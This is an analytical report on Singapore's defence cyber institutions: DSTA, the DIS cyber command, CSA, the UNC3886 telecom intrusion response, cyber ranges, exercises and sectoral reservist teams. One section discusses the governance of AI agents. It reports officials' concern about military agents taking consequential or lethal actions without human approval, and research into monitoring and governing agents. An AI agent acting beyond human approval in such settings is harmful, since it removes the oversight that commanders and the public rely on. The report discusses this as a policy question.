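DSTA can at least object before the SAF commits itself. Lee Hsien Loong, a former prime minister, told its engineers in September 2025 that they must judge the SAF's demands independently and be ready to push back (Lee, 2025, *SM Lee Hsien Loong at DSTA 25th Anniversary Dinner*). In the same speech, he urged them to accept more risk in selected cases to deliver faster, even if the process became "messier" and less controlled. He was speaking about technology in general, but accepting more risk with AI makes the power to stop a system more important,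 because more faults will probably emerge after soldiers start using it.

MINDEF may well have a thorough internal procedure and good reasons to keep the details secret. Without revealing what its systems do, it could still publish who approves them, who can suspend them and whether a major change, such as a new language model inside Gaia, requires fresh approval.

### A warning about AI agents

AI agents make these questions more urgent because they act as well as advise. On 20 July 2026 Joseph Leong, the permanent secretary for defence and MINDEF's most senior civil servant, warned that technology was moving from just a tool to "an actor in its own right". He spoke at the official dinner of the fourth Digital Defence Symposium, a meeting of more than 300 officials and experts from 35 countries. RSIS ran the symposium with a cybersecurity centre that belongs to the defence ministers of the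 Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The line also appears in MINDEF's *Defence Officials and Experts Discuss Building Digital and Information Resilience* (2026).

The full speech, *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong* (Leong, 2026), shows that he meant agents in particular, which already hunt for malware and read millions of log entries on their own. He worried about military agents that have sensitive data and can take highly consequential actions, "including lethal tasks". Leong rejected the idea that calling a machine an actor shifts the blame onto it: "Machines cannot carry responsibility — people and institutions must." He added that officials and commanders could not leave the problem to IT teams.

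The description of the technology had changed within a year, but the view of responsibility stayed the same. In a September 2025 speech published by MINDEF (2025), the speaker had said that "technology is a tool" and that humans must own the consequences of AI.

Leong promised to help ASEAN defence ministries apply 11 existing UN norms for cyberspace, host a regional cyber exercise and strengthen the ASEAN centre, but he announced no policy on AI agents. None seems to have followed from MINDEF by early December 2026. Civilian agencies have been more open about their plans. In GovInsider's *Agentic AI, quantum represent extraordinary moment in tech, says Singapore's Digital Minister*, the digital minister announced a forthcoming release on agentic AI from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), the national cyber authority.

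The closest military counterpart is DSTA's agreement with Mistral, which they announced a month before the dinner. It includes research on how to "evaluate, monitor and govern" agents. This research could give MINDEF the technical means to supervise them, but someone would still have to decide which actions an agent may take without human approval.

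## Who does what in cyber defence?

DCCOM, the DIS's cyber command, defends the military's networks. CSA, a civilian agency, leads national cyber defence. DSTA engineers defensive systems for MINDEF and the SAF. This division is clear enough while an attack stays inside a military network, but much less so when a foreign attacker breaks into a civilian company that the whole country depends on.

### When the military helps civilian operators

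DCCOM inherited the job of defending networks beyond the military's own. In December 2020 the SAF opened a centre to monitor networks around the clock, including those of DSTA, DSO and the defence industry, whose engineers build the military's defences. The centre handled both cybersecurity and network operations, and MINDEF did not say in its 2025 fact sheet whether DCCOM or SAFC4DC took it over.

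DCCOM has two new groups. The Cyber Threat Intelligence Group assesses threats and gives early warning of them, and the Cyber Protection Group works mainly outside the military. MINDEF said that, "when called upon", the Cyber Protection Group helps CSA and other agencies protect critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services such as power, telecommunications and transport. CSA oversees that protection nationally and works with a lead agency for each sector.

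In the best-documented case, a hacking group known as UNC3886 attacked all four of Singapore's major telecommunications companies. According to CSA's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026), the companies detected the intruders and told CSA and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for their sector. More than 100 defenders from six agencies then joined the response, named Operation Cyber Guardian. The attackers reached a few critical systems and stole a small amount of technical data, but CSA found no evidence that they had disrupted services or taken customer records.

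The DIS was one of the six agencies. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo (2026) said that a specialist from its Cyber Protection Group and another from IMDA led teams that studied the affected networks and hunted for intruders in them. So the group does hands-on work in private companies' networks as well as giving advice. The operation had lasted more than eleven months by February 2026, so it began around the time MINDEF announced the group, or earlier.

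DSTA was not among the six, but another of MINDEF's technical bodies, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT), was. CSIT (2025) describes its own tools for analysing malware and hunting for threats. A MINDEF engineering body can therefore take part in a live national operation.

The criteria for requesting military help are secret. Government agencies wrote a classified doctrine in 2020 that sets out who does what in a cyber incident, and Teo said this was the first real operation to use it. The doctrine probably covers when to call on the DIS. The only public information is MINDEF's phrase "when called upon" and this one example, in which the companies went to the civilian agencies first.

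### What DSTA builds

DSTA's best-known cyber project, the Cyber Security Operations Centre 2.0, is older than the DIS. DSTA built it with DSO and MINDEF's Military Security Department, and it won a Defence Technology Prize in October 2020. The first version relied on commercial detection products. The team kept the best of these and added its own sensors and software, according to MINDEF.

The system uses machine learning to search large amounts of data for anomalies. It then scores the alerts so that operators can deal with the most urgent ones first, and recommends a response. The scoring matters because most anomalies are probably harmless, such as an employee logging in at an odd hour, and a poor score could leave a real intrusion at the bottom of the list. The team also automated some routine information gathering and analysis, following procedures it had drawn from past operations.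 MINDEF praised the system but published no detection or false-alarm rates.

DSTA and DSO supplied the engineering, and the Military Security Department supplied operational experience. DCCOM would probably supply that experience now, but no public document describes how it and DSTA divide the work on the system. DSTA's website has only one line about the centre.

A senior engineer at DSTA's Cybersecurity Programme Centre looks for new technology for MINDEF's cybersecurity operations, and his team installs and tunes tools that detect threats on individual computers, according to Smart Nation's *Fighting cyber threats a never-ending battle*. A programme manager at the centre told GovInsider that she leads teams writing custom encryption software to protect defence systems. In a 2025 recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Engineer/ Senior Engineer*, DSTA sought people to develop new security methods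 with AI and machine learning. DSTA's *What We Do* quotes the agency's head of capability development for "Cyber AI". These pages are good evidence that DSTA employs cyber AI engineers, but they don't show how many it has or which of their tools DCCOM uses.

### Who signed the Dragos agreement?

Dragos is an American company that protects operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment such as power stations and trains. Its agreement in Singapore is with the DIS. Brigadier-General Edward Chen, then the service's Defence Cyber Chief, signed it during a national exercise in 2024, and Dragos (2025) announced it on 6 January 2025. The three-year agreement covers joint development of cybersecurity capabilities, planning, training and the exchange of threat information.

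DSTA did not sign the Dragos agreement, which is easy to confuse with DSTA's Oracle contract because Ng Eng Hen mentioned both in the same passage of a speech. He introduced the Dragos deal with the word "separately" and compared it to the DIS's arrangements with Google, Microsoft and two Singaporean companies, Ensign InfoSecurity and ST Engineering. On the civilian side, CSA had signed an earlier agreement with Dragos in August 2023, also for three years (CSA, 2023).

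These are memorandums of understanding, which normally record an intention to cooperate rather than a purchase, so the DIS can sign them without taking over DSTA's job as purchaser. DSTA signs them too. In August 2025 it agreed to work with the French company Schneider Electric on energy technology and the security of operational technology (Gülen, 2025, *Schneider Electric and DSTA team up on green tech and cyber defense*). Both bodies have a partner in the same specialised field, but neither has explained how it shares what it learns with the other.

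### The test centre and the Digital Range

The SAF opened its Cyber Defence Test and Evaluation Centre (CyTEC) in 2015 as a cyber range, which imitates real networks so that defenders can practise safely against simulated attacks. In 2023 MINDEF planned to turn it into a larger SAF Digital Range and finish in 2026. By February 2026 the plan was for only the first phase to start operating that year, with an upgraded CyTEC whose "E" now stands for "Experimentation".

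The upgraded centre should simulate more complicated attacks on networks that closely resemble the SAF's own, with AI helping to do this at scale. MINDEF says civilian agencies, infrastructure owners and companies can train there, and foreign militaries can connect remotely. In its 2023 and 2026 fact sheets on the range, MINDEF presented the project as the work of the DIS and did not mention DSTA. DSTA could well be involved, though, since its Act makes it responsible for acquiring simulation systems.

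CyTEC is also experimenting with AI agents in digital forensics, which means examining computers and records to work out what an intruder did. The agents look for anomalies, help with the analysis and take over repetitive steps, which leaves people more time to hunt for threats. MINDEF's description of the work includes no results. The agents would need to be accurate as well as fast, because missing one trace of an intruder could lead defenders to believe that a compromised network is clean.

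### An AI tool and human planners at the 2025 exercise

The Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise (CIDeX) shows how CyTEC's AI fits into people's work. The DIS and CSA organise it together as part of CSA's national exercise programme. The 2025 exercise ran from 11 to 14 November at the Singapore Institute of Technology, with more than 250 participants from the DIS, CSA and 33 other organisations. For the first time, all 11 critical sectors took part, according to MINDEF's *AI-Enabled Capabilities and Collaboration with Industry Elevate Defence of Critical Infrastructure* (2025).

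The work went roughly as follows:

1. An AI tool that CyTEC had developed suggested ways in which an attack might unfold.
2. A planning and control team chose from and refined these ideas to make realistic scenarios. Technology companies, including Dragos and Google Cloud, also gave advice on the scenarios.
3. Participants had six days of hands-on training.
4. During the exercise, the planning team launched simulated attacks on office networks and on test versions of a 5G network, a power supply and a railway. Teams from the participating organisations defended them.

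The tool can presumably suggest more possibilities than a few planners would think of, while the planners know which ones are plausible and what the participants need to practise. Its suggestions may be wrong, but this use of it is sensible because a bad idea wastes some of the planners' time and harms no real network. MINDEF did not publish how many suggestions the planners kept, or compare the scenarios with those of earlier years, so the tool's contribution is unclear.

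The planning team included people from DSTA, the DIS, CSA and three other civilian agencies, so DSTA's engineers helped to design and run the attacks. This work draws on the same knowledge as building defences. The exercise is also one of the few published examples of DSTA and DIS staff working on the same cyber team.

DCCOM also trains abroad and with foreign forces. Defence Cyber Marvel, an exercise run by the British Army Cyber Association, took place in Singapore from 9 to 13 February 2026. More than 2,500 people from 29 nations took part, some of them connecting from outside Singapore, according to MINDEF's *Singapore’s Digital and Intelligence Service Participates in Multilateral Cyber Defence Exercise* (2026). DCCOM and the British armed forces formed a combined team to defend infrastructure, government and company networks against simulated attacks. The DIS formed a joint team with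 a Latvian cyber unit at Locked Shields, another exercise that year, according to MINDEF's *Digital and Intelligence Service Concludes Participation in Multinational Exercise Locked Shields 2026* (2026).

### Reservists for each sector

On 27 February 2026 MINDEF announced Sectoral Cyber Defence Teams, made up of regulars and national servicemen. The teams belong to DCCOM's Cyber Protection Group and support CSA. The SAF wants to help infrastructure owners before an attack as well as after one.

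Each team matches one of the country's critical sectors. NSmen can volunteer through the Enhanced Expertise Deployment Scheme, and the SAF then groups those it selects by sector. For example, someone who secures power-company systems in civilian life could join the energy team. MINDEF also expects the teams to build communities where specialists from the same sector share good practice.

This gives DCCOM knowledge that it would struggle to develop itself, since few soldiers run a telephone network or a power grid. But it may not add many people in an emergency. If attackers hit several power companies at once, those companies would want to keep the same specialists the SAF wanted to call up. An NSman might also have to inspect a competitor's network. MINDEF did not explain how it would handle either problem.

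The teams were due to deploy from June 2026 in sectors including telecommunications, energy and transport, according to FCC Singapore's *MINDEF to Deploy Sectoral Cybersecurity Teams to Help Protect Essential Services*, which summarises a Straits Times article. It is unclear whether they did. MINDEF's own fact sheet gave no date or team sizes.

### Is the SAF accountable for attacks on civilians?

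In a March 2025 speech, Defence Minister Ng Eng Hen argued that cooperation between agencies is a "process requirement" and does not settle who is accountable (Ng, 2025, *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*). He said that if the threat comes from outside the country, responsibility "falls squarely on the SAF", whether or not the attacker uses physical force.

He had three main reasons. The border between civilian and military IT is porous. The public expects the defence budget to pay for protection against new external threats, as it did with terrorism. The SAF also depends on civilian networks, because its regulars and NSmen live in homes and work in offices that need power and connectivity. A long outage could make it harder to mobilise them.

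The SAF has little control over the systems it would be responsible for. Private companies own many of them, and CSA oversees their protection. Civilian ministers have been placing more responsibility on the owners. Tan (2026), in *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How at the Committee of Supply Debate*, told Parliament that owners must take responsibility for their own systems. According to GovInsider's *Singapore to hold senior management of CIIs responsible for future breaches* (2026), CSA planned to update its code of practice later in 2026, and senior managers would be responsible for future breaches. A company that neglects its security could let a foreign attacker in long before anyone calls the DIS.

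Ng's test also depends on knowing where an attack comes from, but defenders often have to respond before they know. When Teo and CSA described the telecommunications attack in February 2026, neither named a country behind it.

That operation fits CSA's lead role better than it fits Ng's argument. The companies reported to civilian agencies, CSA and IMDA published the details, and the minister in charge of cybersecurity explained the attack to the public, while the DIS supplied specialists. The attack was a mild test, though, because nobody lost phone service. After a national blackout, many people might well ask, as Ng predicted, what the armed forces had been doing.

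His argument is more convincing as a reason for the SAF to prepare than as an account of who is in charge, since an organisation that has to wait to be called in cannot fairly take all the blame. Ng's successor, Chan Chun Sing, agreed in *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing* (2025) that the line between military and civilian threats is increasingly blurred, but he did not claim that the SAF alone was accountable. He described DCCOM as a "focal point" for working with CSA and infrastructure owners.

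### The October 2026 measures

Singapore launched a new national cybersecurity strategy on 13 October 2026. CSA's summary in *Press Releases* covers critical infrastructure, AI and quantum risks, international partnerships and the cyber workforce, and mentions no new duties for the DIS or DSTA. The main new task goes to CSA, whose command centre will run a service from 2027 that blocks known phishing and malware sites for users in Singapore (Chee, 2026, *Singapore refreshes cyber strategy with new national tool to block malware*). The police had already set up a Cyber Command in July to pursue scammers and cybercriminals. The full strategy may say more about the military than the summary does, and the classified doctrine could assign tasks that neither document reveals.

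A day later IMDA announced the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce, which will help telecommunications and media companies defend themselves against attackers who use AI. It has more than 20 leaders and experts from telecommunications, media, cybersecurity and AI, and should publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). IMDA does not appear to have given the DIS or DSTA a formal role, although DIS specialists had spent months hunting for intruders in the same telecommunications companies' networks.
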